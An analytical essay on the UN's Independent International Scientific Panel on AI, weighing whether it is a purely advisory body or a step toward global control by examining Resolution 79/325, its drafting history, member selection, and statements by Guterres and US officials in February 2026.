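# The UN Scientific Panel on AI: Advisory Body or Global Control? The Two Descriptions of February 2026

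## The UN panel on AI and the two descriptions of it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess research on AI for the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three-year terms. Their main product is an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

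Within eight days of the appointment, two different descriptions of the Panel had appeared. UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented it as an independent source of scientific information, and the news agency AFP likened it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The American conservative site Breitbart described the Panel as a drive for centralised global governance. On the day of Breitbart's article, the head of the US delegation told a summit in New Delhi that his government totally rejects global governance of AI.

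### The Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who received the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the other members work at universities, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, but a few work for companies with a direct interest in AI, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The United States, China and Germany each have two nationals on the Panel, and no other country has more than one. But at least eight members hold posts at American universities, including the Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon.

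All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of a government or an employer. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, created both the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). The Panel is a group of experts whose annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should inform the choices governments face without telling them which to make. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York, where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss cooperation on AI and the Panel presents its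 report.

Guterres has distinguished the Panel from the Global Dialogue in his speeches. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, he named policy, science and capacity as three pillars of the UN's work on AI and put the Dialogue under policy. At the Dialogue's first session in July 2026, he told delegates that the Panel would supply the evidence and that "the Dialogue must now give the world direction", according to the UN transcript.

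The division of labour between the Panel and the Global Dialogue matters because the best-known sentence on each side of the dispute comes from a passage about the Dialogue. Guterres said that regulating AI is not the UN's role when he introduced his account of the Dialogue, which meets yearly. The American speech in New Delhi criticised the Dialogue by name and never mentioned the Panel. Applying either sentence to the Panel requires some further reason.

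### From the Global Digital Compact to New Delhi

The idea of a scientific panel dates from 2023. After ChatGPT's release, Guterres asked a group of technologists and academics, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, how the world might govern AI safely. The group spent nearly a year on the question. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the Panel grew out of the group's conclusion that international discussions needed a factual basis in science. UN member states took up the proposal in September 2024 in the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital technology that committed them to establish a panel and start a dialogue.

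Negotiating the terms took most of the following year. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and put out an outline in February 2025, a first draft in March and four revisions by July. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), one draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and a later one for a negotiated declaration. The final text provided only for consultations on "common understandings". These compromises concerned what the Global Dialogue might lead to, not the Panel's reports. The UN General Assembly then adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote.

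On 4 February 2026 Guterres announced his 40 nominees, 19 women and 21 men. Lennon warned in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, an article for the UN's news service, that such a large and varied group might struggle to reach consensus. The General Assembly held a recorded vote on the appointments on 12 February, at the request of the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions.

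Six days later the Press Trust of India, a news agency, published an interview with Guterres ahead of his visit to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a yearly series of international meetings on AI. The agency's report, which ThePrint published as *Not UN’s role to regulate AI, says Guterres* (2026), is the main source for the description of the Panel as an adviser. In it, Guterres called the Panel a "fantastic source" of information for governments and the public.

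In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered on 19 February, Guterres announced that the Panel was in place and urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to its work. Malay Mail's *UN chief warns AI cannot be left to ‘whims of a few’* (2026) led instead with his line about billionaires and his request for a $3 billion fund for poorer countries.

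On 20 February, at an event on the margins of the summit, Guterres argued for "science-led governance" of AI, which he called an accelerator for solutions (UN News, *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*, 2026). The same day, Kratsios said as head of the US delegation, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). AFP covered both men in one dispatch, published in The Korea Times as *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026), and added the comparison with the IPCC in its own words. Breitbart's article also came out that day.

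### Regulation, governance, authority and influence

Much of the quarrel turns on four words that people use loosely. A restaurant kitchen is enough to separate them.

Regulation means binding rules with a way to enforce them. A food hygiene code is regulation because an inspector can close a restaurant that breaks it.

Governance is wider and includes everything that steers conduct, from binding rules to standards, shared tests and voluntary agreements. The code helps protect the restaurant's customers from food poisoning, but so do the lessons taught in cooking schools, the temperature checks that a trade association recommends and the supplier's promise to keep the vans cold. These are all part of the governance of food safety, though an inspector enforces only some of them.

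Authority is a recognised power to give instructions that others must follow. For example, when a head chef tells a cook to throw out yesterday's fish, the cook has to do it.

To influence people is to affect what they decide without having the power to instruct them. A newspaper critic's bad review of a fish dish may well lead the restaurant to take it off the menu, but the critic cannot order the restaurant to do so.

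Given these meanings, the two sentences of February 2026 do not contradict each other, because Guterres denied that the UN should *regulate* AI, while Kratsios rejected global *governance* of it. Someone could accept both statements, or accept the first and oppose the second, as Guterres evidently does, since he told the summit that governance should be science-led. The Global Digital Compact uses "governance" in the same broad way. Under the heading of international AI governance, member states promised to assess where the technology is going, share good practice, build skills in developing countries and promote human oversight. In this sense, an annual scientific report counts as governance even if it never leads to a rule. Kratsios does not object to governance at home. He called "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" necessary to earn the public's trust, and insisted that governance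 of AI must be local.

The distinction between authority and influence matters more in judging the Panel, because nobody disputes that its founders want it to have influence. When the resolution passed, the United Nations described the Panel as a bridge between research and policymaking that would help countries make informed decisions about governing AI. Evidence that a minister changed a policy after reading the Panel's report would therefore fit both descriptions, unless it showed that the minister had to change it, which would fit only the description of the Panel as global control.

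Some cases fall between advice and control. Suppose a city council decides that only restaurants with three stars from a particular critic may keep their licences. The critic has gained no authority, but a restaurant can now lose its licence because of a review. Advice can become binding in this way whenever a body with authority adopts it. If the two sides debated the question, much of their disagreement would be about whether to call this control by the adviser or a choice by the council.

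### The two descriptions as claims

Each description is what communication scholars call a frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent in a text to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the passage. A frame can consist entirely of true statements and still mislead through what it leaves out.

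The advice frame presents the Panel as a scientific adviser modelled on the IPCC. In this frame, the problem is that AI is moving faster than anyone's understanding of it and governments are guessing, and the remedy is evidence that all countries can share. The control frame presents the Panel as a step towards centralised UN direction of AI. In this frame, the problem is the UN itself, the cause is officials' preoccupation with risk, and the remedy is for each nation to run its own AI policy.

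A frame is hard to test as a whole, so the table breaks each one into three claims, deliberately stated in strong terms. No single speaker made all three claims on either side. The Press Trust of India's report, for instance, does not mention the IPCC.

| Claim about the Panel | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice frame: it only assesses research | Reports that summarise studies and leave the choice of policy open | Reports that tell governments which laws to pass |
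| Advice frame: it binds nobody | Governments may ignore its findings without penalty | A duty to comply, or a cost for refusing |
| Advice frame: it follows the IPCC | A similar mandate, membership and way of agreeing texts | Differences on those points that change what the body can do |
| Control frame: it directs AI policy | Instructions or targets for states or companies | Findings that states and companies may use as they like |
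| Control frame: it expects obedience | Demands for compliance, with checks or sanctions | No such demands, or no means of pressing them |
| Control frame: it answers to nobody | No outside body can choose its members, question it or end it | An outside body holds those powers and uses them |

The first two claims in one frame contradict the first two in the other. If the Panel binds nobody, it has no right to be obeyed, though it may hope to be. The last claims are compatible, because how closely a body resembles the IPCC does not determine whether it is accountable. The IPCC comparison also reassures only people who trust the IPCC. Kratsios listed climate among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he said serve as excuses for centralisation, and someone who shares his view might take the comparison as a warning.

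A milder version of the control frame holds that the Panel controls nothing today but is a first step toward control. This is a forecast, so the claims in the table can't settle it, though they can show whether anything has moved in that direction so far.

### The evidence and its limits

Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims. The first is the Panel's founding texts, the Global Digital Compact and Resolution 79/325. They are the best evidence of what powers the Panel has, since a UN body gets its mandate from the states that create it, but poor evidence of how much influence its reports have in practice.

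Statements by Guterres and by American officials are good evidence of what each side wants or fears, but they do not determine what the Panel is. Guterres was promoting a new institution, and Kratsios was promoting an export programme for American AI in the same speech. On 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. That goes well beyond an annual report, and it is evidence of what he would like governments to build but only indirect evidence of what the 40 experts do.

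News reports show how the two descriptions reached the public and which facts each outlet selected. They are weak evidence of what the Panel is, because reporters condense what they are told. The sentence about regulation not being the UN's role is the Press Trust of India's paraphrase, not a quotation, and the word "advisory" in SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) is AFP's wording.

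The IPCC's record of several decades can show what happens to scientific advice once governments start to rely on it. The Panel does not yet have such a record. How far the IPCC's experience applies to the Panel depends on how similar the two bodies are.

The most direct way to judge what the Panel does is by its conduct, but so far the record is short. Guterres and the co-chairs presented a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026), and by early December the members had served less than ten months of a 36-month term. An instruction to governments in that time would be strong evidence for the control frame. The absence of one would be weaker evidence against it, since a new body has reasons to be cautious. Influence is even harder to judge from so short a record, because a government that cites the Panel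 may have made up its mind before the Panel existed.

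## What the founding resolution lets the panel do

Resolution 79/325 is four pages long. Paragraphs 1 to 3 set up the Panel, paragraphs 4 to 8 set up the Global Dialogue, and paragraphs 9 to 12 cover the work, staff, funding and future of both. Paragraph 1 contains almost everything the Panel may do.

### The Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly tasked the Panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution does not give it a laboratory, a budget for experiments or access to AI models. The Panel must produce one summary report a year. It can also write thematic briefs, which are papers on single topics chosen by its members, whenever it thinks them necessary.

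The panel's members also elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear what governments think of the work. Governments can complain at these sessions, but they have no right to edit the report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its findings need no UN review or approval, and the UN staff who support it do not direct its scientific work.

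The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This is the main limit on its content, and its meaning can be disputed. Suppose the Panel found that safety tests by outsiders catch more faults than tests by the developers themselves. That finding would be policy-relevant, but telling governments to require outside tests would be prescriptive. A finding that one of five countries' testing laws is clearly better than the others would be harder to classify. The Assembly appointed nobody to decide such cases, so the Panel's members will mostly decide for themselves.

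The resolution's preamble limits both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the "non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons and much else that governments guard most closely. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence report that recommended the Panel, notes that civilian uses of general-purpose AI are not easy to separate from military ones. A bank's security team or a military hacking unit could use the same system to find flaws in software, and the resolution has no rule for such systems.

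Under paragraph 2, candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But nobody has to publish the disclosures, and there is no penalty for leaving something out. The European Commission, by contrast, publishes declarations of interest from the experts who advise it under the EU's AI Act. Panel members are also unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025), so most will need income from elsewhere. Conflicts of interest on the Panel were in dispute by September 2026.

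The Panel has no budget of its own. In paragraph 10 the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources", and in paragraph 11 it encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute money, which must be disclosed publicly. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* (2025) pointed out that the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the Panel's staff, had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The brief called for clear vetting of such money and warned, more generally, that rich technology sponsors might use funding to gain political influence. With this funding, the Panel seems more at risk of depending on companies than of dominating them.

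Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, during a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for 2027. It is not required to decide, and the text sets no date for the mandate to lapse if it doesn't.

### A test of powers

A body that controlled AI would need some way to make others act. The table lists five powers that regulators commonly have and shows whether the resolution gives each one to the panel.

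| Power | What it would mean for AI | In Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Writing safety standards that developers must meet | Absent: reports must be non-prescriptive |
| Inspecting | Entering data centres or testing models on demand | Absent: the Panel works from existing research |
| Compelling data | Ordering companies or states to hand over information | Absent: the Panel may only "consult informally" |
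| Punishing | Fining a company or imposing sanctions on a state | Absent: the text contains no penalties |
| Licensing | Approving models before training or release | Absent: nobody needs the Panel's approval |

The wording in the resolution closest to an order is "requires" in paragraph 2, which applies to people who want to join the Panel.

Other international bodies do have powers of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has safeguards agreements with 182 states. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, the agency combines inspections and monitoring with the threat of UN Security Council action. Safety standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization have force because an airline that fails to meet them can lose access to foreign markets.

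A defender of the control frame could reply that some bodies secure compliance without any such powers. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. But its members review one another's performance, and its recommendations are so widely accepted that a country or company that ignores them damages its reputation. The advisers cited the task force as a useful template for AI. A sixth power to look for in the resolution is therefore the power to grade countries or companies. The resolution contains no review procedure and no standard to grade them against. A thematic brief comparing developers' safety records would come closest, and the text does not clearly rule one out.

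Experts can also gain power by advising a regulator. The EU has its own 60-member scientific panel, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, described its job as supporting the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, which is binding law. The EU panel's warnings go to officials who can act on them. The UN Panel presents its findings to a two-day meeting and to the General Assembly, which for the most part can only make recommendations to states.

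### Why the resolution does not bind states

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and "make recommendations" to member states, to the Security Council or to both. Articles 11, 13 and 14 also provide for recommendations, on subjects from disarmament to health. A state can ignore a recommendation without breaking the Charter. The power to take enforcement action against a state belongs to the Security Council.

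Most Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly's decisions about the UN's own affairs do take effect. Under Article 17 it approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, and under Article 19 a member that falls two years behind with its payments can lose its vote. Article 22 lets it create the subsidiary bodies it needs. Setting up the Panel was an internal decision of this sort, so it took effect whether or not a particular government liked it. A government that rejects the Panel may still help to pay for it, since its dues support the UN staff on whom the Secretary-General can draw, though the resolution did not increase those dues.

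Recommendations can also become law over time. In the Institut de Droit International's *The Elaboration of General Multilateral Conventions And of Non-contractual Instruments* (1987), a commission of international lawyers confirmed that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules binding on states in their dealings with one another. It also listed ways a resolution can contribute to law. States may follow a recommended rule until it becomes customary law, or a resolution may set out the subjects and policies of a future treaty. Adoption by consensus adds to a resolution's authority, and provisions for supervising compliance can help new law emerge.

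Resolution 79/325 does well on consensus, one of the factors on the commission's list, because it passed without a vote. The United States did ask for a vote at the same meeting, but on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The resolution does poorly on the other factors, since it contains no rule of conduct for states that could become custom and no procedure for checking compliance. Only paragraph 11 asks states to do anything, and it just encourages them to give money, so the resolution would require almost nothing of governments even if every Assembly resolution were binding.

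### Paragraph 8 and the drafts behind it

If the resolution contains a route to global rules, it is most likely in paragraph 8. That paragraph has the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact and to "further discussions". The text puts no limit on where those discussions may lead, so if the talks went well, they could become the first stage of a treaty.

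Several of the resolution's backers want binding or at least common frameworks. After the February 2026 vote on the appointments, Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, told the Assembly that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, recalled the bloc's calls for "comprehensive international frameworks". These two statements and paragraph 8 are the best evidence in the founding record that the resolution's supporters hope for more than reports.

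But paragraph 8 gives the task to governments. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs it mentions, with a new pair for each Dialogue. The first pair came from El Salvador and Estonia, and they are separate from Bengio and Ressa, who lead the Panel. Paragraph 8 does not mention the Panel, so it gives the Panel no seat in the consultations. The Panel's findings reach the consultations indirectly. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, the Dialogue's co-chairs summarize the meeting, and the consultations take the summaries into account, along with contributions from "other stakeholders". The Panel has no authority over the outcome, but its report could still influence it, for instance by drawing attention to a risk that few governments had considered.

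This paragraph was contested, and its content changed between drafts. The second revised draft (Rev 2) asked only for a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact. Rev 3, which reached the UN General Assembly on 24 June 2025, introduced the contentious plan for a separate Assembly resolution. Rev 4 replaced that plan with a declaration that companies and other groups could have endorsed.

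Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain who led the talks, called Rev 4 the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, in which a text goes through unless somebody objects before a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The text the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later was different, which suggests that somebody did object. It no longer contained the declaration or the word "negotiations", which CADE judged the most significant change between Rev 4 and the final text.

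| Subject | Rev 2 (4 June) | Rev 3 (24 June) | Rev 4 (17 July) | Final (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned outcome on AI governance | Chapter in the Compact's review | Assembly resolution | Negotiated declaration | Consultations on common understandings |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Most members allowed | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
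| Governments' nominations | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
| Future of the Panel | "Shall be reviewed" | Continuation "may be" decided | Continuation "may be" decided | Continuation "may be" decided |

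Most changes to the Panel itself made it easier for outsiders to monitor, by requiring disclosure, making donations public and having the Panel meet with the Assembly more often. None of the three drafts gave the Panel any of the five powers in the earlier table, so negotiators did not remove any of them.

Two changes favour the control frame a little. The compulsory review of the Panel became optional, although the new wording also makes it clearer that the Assembly can end the mandate. Rev 4 also added a line encouraging UN agencies to consider the contributions of the Panel and the Dialogue, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted. The line remains in paragraph 9 of the final resolution, where it covers the agencies' work helping countries build skills and infrastructure for AI. The Panel's conclusions might therefore be reflected in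 the programmes offered to governments that rely on such help. A government could decline them, but a poor country may not feel very free to do so.

### The agency that the UN's advisers left for later

The 2024 advisory report offers the best support for the idea that the Panel is a first step toward something stronger. Guterres had asked the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to consider whether the world needed a new international agency for AI, and it decided against recommending one. In its view, nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement", and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. In its proposal for what became the Global Dialogue, the body wrote that this "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI".

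The advisers did not rule out an agency, however. They wrote that member states might need to consider an institution with enforcement powers if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They said it could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify that states keep their obligations. The possible triggers they suggested included the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person or organisation, and signs of superintelligence.

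The advisers thought that, as part of this plan, the scientific panel could commission research on when those thresholds were near, and that the panel could itself "be evolved to match emerging needs". The idea that the Panel might one day serve a stronger regime therefore appears in the report that recommended it and was not invented by critics, although the same report leaves any decision to start a formal process to member states.

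The Assembly adopted very little of this. Resolution 79/325 mentions no agency and no thresholds, and because the panel's task is to synthesise existing research, it has no clear mandate to commission new work. The advisers had also wanted quarterly research digests, special reports on gaps in governance and a Dialogue twice a year at which states would voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The Assembly approved only one report and one Dialogue a year, and the Dialogue's list of subjects does not include incident-sharing. Governments would have to negotiate a new agreement to create an agency with inspectors, and a treaty generally binds only the states that join it.

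The advisers' report is also a source of the comparison with the IPCC. It named the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents, and it likened the Panel's link with the Dialogue to the IPCC's link with the UN's climate conference. Resolution 79/325 never mentions the IPCC, so the Panel's founding text does not require it to work as the IPCC does.

### How the UN chose the 40 members

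Applications opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. Anyone except a UN employee could apply, with an online form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. At least 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres named three bodies that reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture.

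Paragraph 3 set out the criteria for Guterres's list of 40: expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. He also had to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The Assembly did not rank these criteria, so two people applying them honestly could have chosen quite different lists from the same 2,600 names. The United States has criticised the selection.

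An earlier draft of the resolution, Rev 1 of May 2025, would have given the choice of Panel members to a 20-person appointment committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Secretary-General would have picked half of the committee. Governments would have nominated the other half, for election by a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would also have discussed the Panel's work twice a year. Rev 2 dropped both bodies and had the Secretary-General draw up the list. A committee would have made the choice less dependent on one official, but it would also have given governments more opportunities to bargain over names.

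Rev 2 described the Secretary-General's recommendations as a "closed list". The final text drops the word "closed", but the Assembly still voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine supported creating the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. As it could not vote on him separately, Ukraine abstained on the whole list.

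### What "unelected" and "unaccountable" can mean

Governments voted in the Panel's members on a single list with no rival candidates. Citizens had no vote, so in that sense the members are unelected, like judges in many countries and almost all scientific advisers. How much this matters depends on what the members can do. People have good reason to want a vote on those who make their laws, but less reason to want one on those who summarise research, and a scientist who had to campaign for a seat might have trouble reporting unpopular findings. The lack of a public vote matters more if the Panel's reports come to determine which problems governments discuss, since nobody chose the members to set priorities.

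The Assembly can question the Panel up to twice a year, so the Panel is not "unaccountable" in that sense. The word could also mean that nobody can dismiss the Panel, and the resolution gives only a partial answer to that charge. The Assembly can decide at the 2027 review whether to continue the mandate, and the members' terms end in February 2029, but the text has no procedure for removing one member before then or for correcting a faulty report. The word might also mean that outsiders cannot see how the Panel reaches its conclusions. The resolution does not require the Panel to publish its working methods. At the appointment meeting, the representative of the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

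Some of these gaps follow from the Panel's independence. If governments could rewrite the report or dismiss a member over an unwelcome finding, the Panel would be more accountable but less useful as a source of evidence.

The Panel answers to the Assembly, where the United States has one vote, the same as Saint Kitts and Nevis. A government that loses there by 117 votes to 2 may reasonably feel that the Panel does not answer to it. Like any other state, it cannot close the Panel down alone, but it can ignore the Panel's report without penalty.

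## What Guterres said about the panel

Guterres described the Panel in public on five days in February 2026. The UN published his full remarks for 4, 12 and 19 February. The sources for the other two days are a Press Trust of India report of an interview (18 February) and a UN News account (20 February), so only the words they put in quotation marks can be taken as his exact wording.

| Date | Occasion | What the Panel would do | Mentions of regulation |
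|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Press conference, New York | Provide "an authoritative reference point" | None |
| 12 February | Statement on the appointments | Give "independent and impartial assessments" | None |
| 18 February | Press Trust of India interview | Tell the world "where are we in relation to AI" | Only in the agency's paraphrase |
| 19 February | Opening of the New Delhi summit | Help replace "hype and fear with shared evidence" | "Unregulated AI" and "regulators" |
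| 20 February | Event beside the summit | Provide "a shared baseline of analysis" | None in the UN News account |

### The statements from New York

When Guterres announced his nominees on 4 February, he said, "No country can see the full picture alone" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He wanted "shared understandings to build effective guardrails" but did not say who would build them. A guardrail could be a national law, a treaty or a filter that a company adds to its chatbot.

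A reference point can be "authoritative" simply because people trust it, as they trust a dictionary, though the phrase might worry a critic. If governments came to trust the Panel in that way, a minister who disagreed with its findings would have to explain why. The Panel would then have strong influence on governments, but no authority over them.

Reporters asked first about money. Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting pointed out that the UN expected to run short of cash in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue, and asked how a system with no money could support the Panel. Guterres replied that a project of global interest would find funding. When a reporter asked why he was confident that the United States would pay its dues, he said that "obligations are obligations" and that it wasn't a matter of confidence.

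In the last question, a reporter from Al Jazeera Arabic mentioned the use of AI in Gaza and asked how the Panel's report would deal with it. Guterres called the weaponization of AI a major concern. He said he hoped the Panel would be "a very important instrument to clarify what exactly is happening", including which technologies exist and how people use them, so that the Dialogue could discuss the risks in July.

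Resolution 79/325 limits both bodies to non-military matters, so Guterres was hoping for work outside the Panel's mandate. Governments were already discussing military AI elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025 and how the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. Guterres had also published the first Secretary-General's report on military AI. He may have meant only that the Panel could explain civilian technology that armies also use, but the question was about weapons and he did not mention the limit.

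Guterres was more careful in his statement of 12 February, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He said the Panel's work would "inform collective dialogue on AI and support decisions based on evidence and solidarity". He also gave a reason for having a Panel that is left out when it is described as global control. Many governments have few AI experts of their own, and he said the Panel's scientific insight would let them take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

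### The Press Trust of India interview

ThePrint's 18 February report contains the denial three times, in the headline, the opening sentence and a passage near the middle. All three are paraphrases tied to the Global Dialogue. The middle passage then quotes him describing the Dialogue as a "platform where everybody can come and everybody can discuss". He hoped the participants might "eventually come to some possible consensus" on how to get the most from AI and reduce its risks.

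Earlier, the report quotes Guterres directly as saying that the Panel would report on advances, discoveries and risks "in a totally independent way". He said this would help governments make the right decisions and inform public opinion, which he thought very important in democracies such as India. These remarks support the description of the Panel as an advisory body better than the famous sentence does, because they are his own words and are about the Panel.

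Without the original wording, nobody can tell how much Guterres was ruling out. The agency's paraphrase could fairly summarize a statement that the UN *should not* regulate AI, which would mean he was giving up an ambition, or that it *does not*, which would describe a limit he might be glad to see lifted.

In a second paraphrase, Lennon wrote for the UN's own news service that Guterres was "underscoring the urgency of regulating the breakthrough technology" at the press conference of 4 February. The transcript doesn't contain the word "regulate" in any form. Within two weeks, one reporter wrote that Guterres had urged regulation and another that he had disclaimed it, but neither quoted him using the word. UN staff also use it loosely. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, lists the Panel's warnings about catastrophic harm in an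 "AI regulation timeline", although the Panel doesn't regulate anything.

Both paraphrases can be accurate, since someone can think regulation is urgent and still want national governments to do it. "The UN" can also mean either the staff who work for Guterres or the 193 member states. In July 2023 he urged member states to agree on "a global framework to regulate" the use of AI and similar technology in counter-terrorism, and to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Both would be regulation agreed at the UN, but states would make the rules. This distinction would do little to reassure a critic who objects to global rules of any kind.

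### The two speeches in New Delhi

At the summit's opening on 19 February, Guterres spent only a few sentences on the Panel and said more about the Dialogue. He wanted the Dialogue "to align efforts" and "to advance on common safety measures", which he called the foundation for interoperability, meaning that systems and safety checks from one country work with those of another. He expected the result to build trust among regulators and businesses across borders, which assumes that countries will keep their own regulators. He also said that no child should be "a test subject for unregulated AI". Preventing that would require regulation, but national laws would be enough.

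The speech of 20 February is more useful to critics because Guterres gave the Panel itself a part in coordination. According to UN News, he said that the Panel's analysis would help member states "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination". Countries could use guidance from the Panel and the Dialogue to align their "technical baselines". Otherwise, he warned, "fragmentation wins", and regions end up with "incompatible policies and technical standards" that raise costs, weaken safety and widen divides.

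Other lines from the same speech fit an advisory role. Guterres said that policy "cannot be built on guesswork" and that the Panel would help countries "anchor choices in evidence", so countries would still make the choices. He also expected the Panel to help them see effects on children and jobs early enough to prepare.

In the UN News account, Guterres's phrase "science informs" introduces a demand for human control of AI, with "meaningful human oversight" of important decisions in justice, healthcare and credit. The phrase is mainly about people and machines, a contrast he also made in July when he said that "machines can inform, but humans must decide", according to the United Nations. "Science informs" also sounds like a promise that the Panel will advise and governments will decide. Defenders of the Panel who quote it as a limit on the Panel's powers overstate what it means, though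 it doesn't weaken their case.

### Shared tests and shared law

Aligning technical baselines could mean little more than agreeing on how to measure things. Suppose three cities agree to measure the temperature of restaurant fridges with the same type of thermometer, placed on the same shelf. One city closes any kitchen with a fridge above five degrees, another publishes the readings and lets diners judge, and the third files them away. All three use the same test, but each sets its own rules for what happens when a fridge is too warm.

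A shared AI test could work in the same way. It might consist of a fixed set of requests for help with making a biological weapon and a method of scoring the answers. One government could ban any model that scores badly, while another could only require the developer to publish the score. A shared law would also require every government to respond in the same way, by keeping the failing model off the market.

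Shared tests would let companies run one set of checks instead of a different set for every country. This is the most persuasive part of Guterres's argument about costs, and it doesn't require any government to give up its own rules, because countries with quite different laws can still accept each other's test results.

Critics still have some good replies. Choosing what to test is partly political, because a set of tests that covers racial bias but not censorship will make some systems look safer than others. A shared test also makes a shared law easier to write, since the definitions already exist. Guterres complained of incompatible *policies* as well as incompatible standards. Making policies compatible goes beyond measurement and, depending on how far it went, could limit what a national parliament was free to do.

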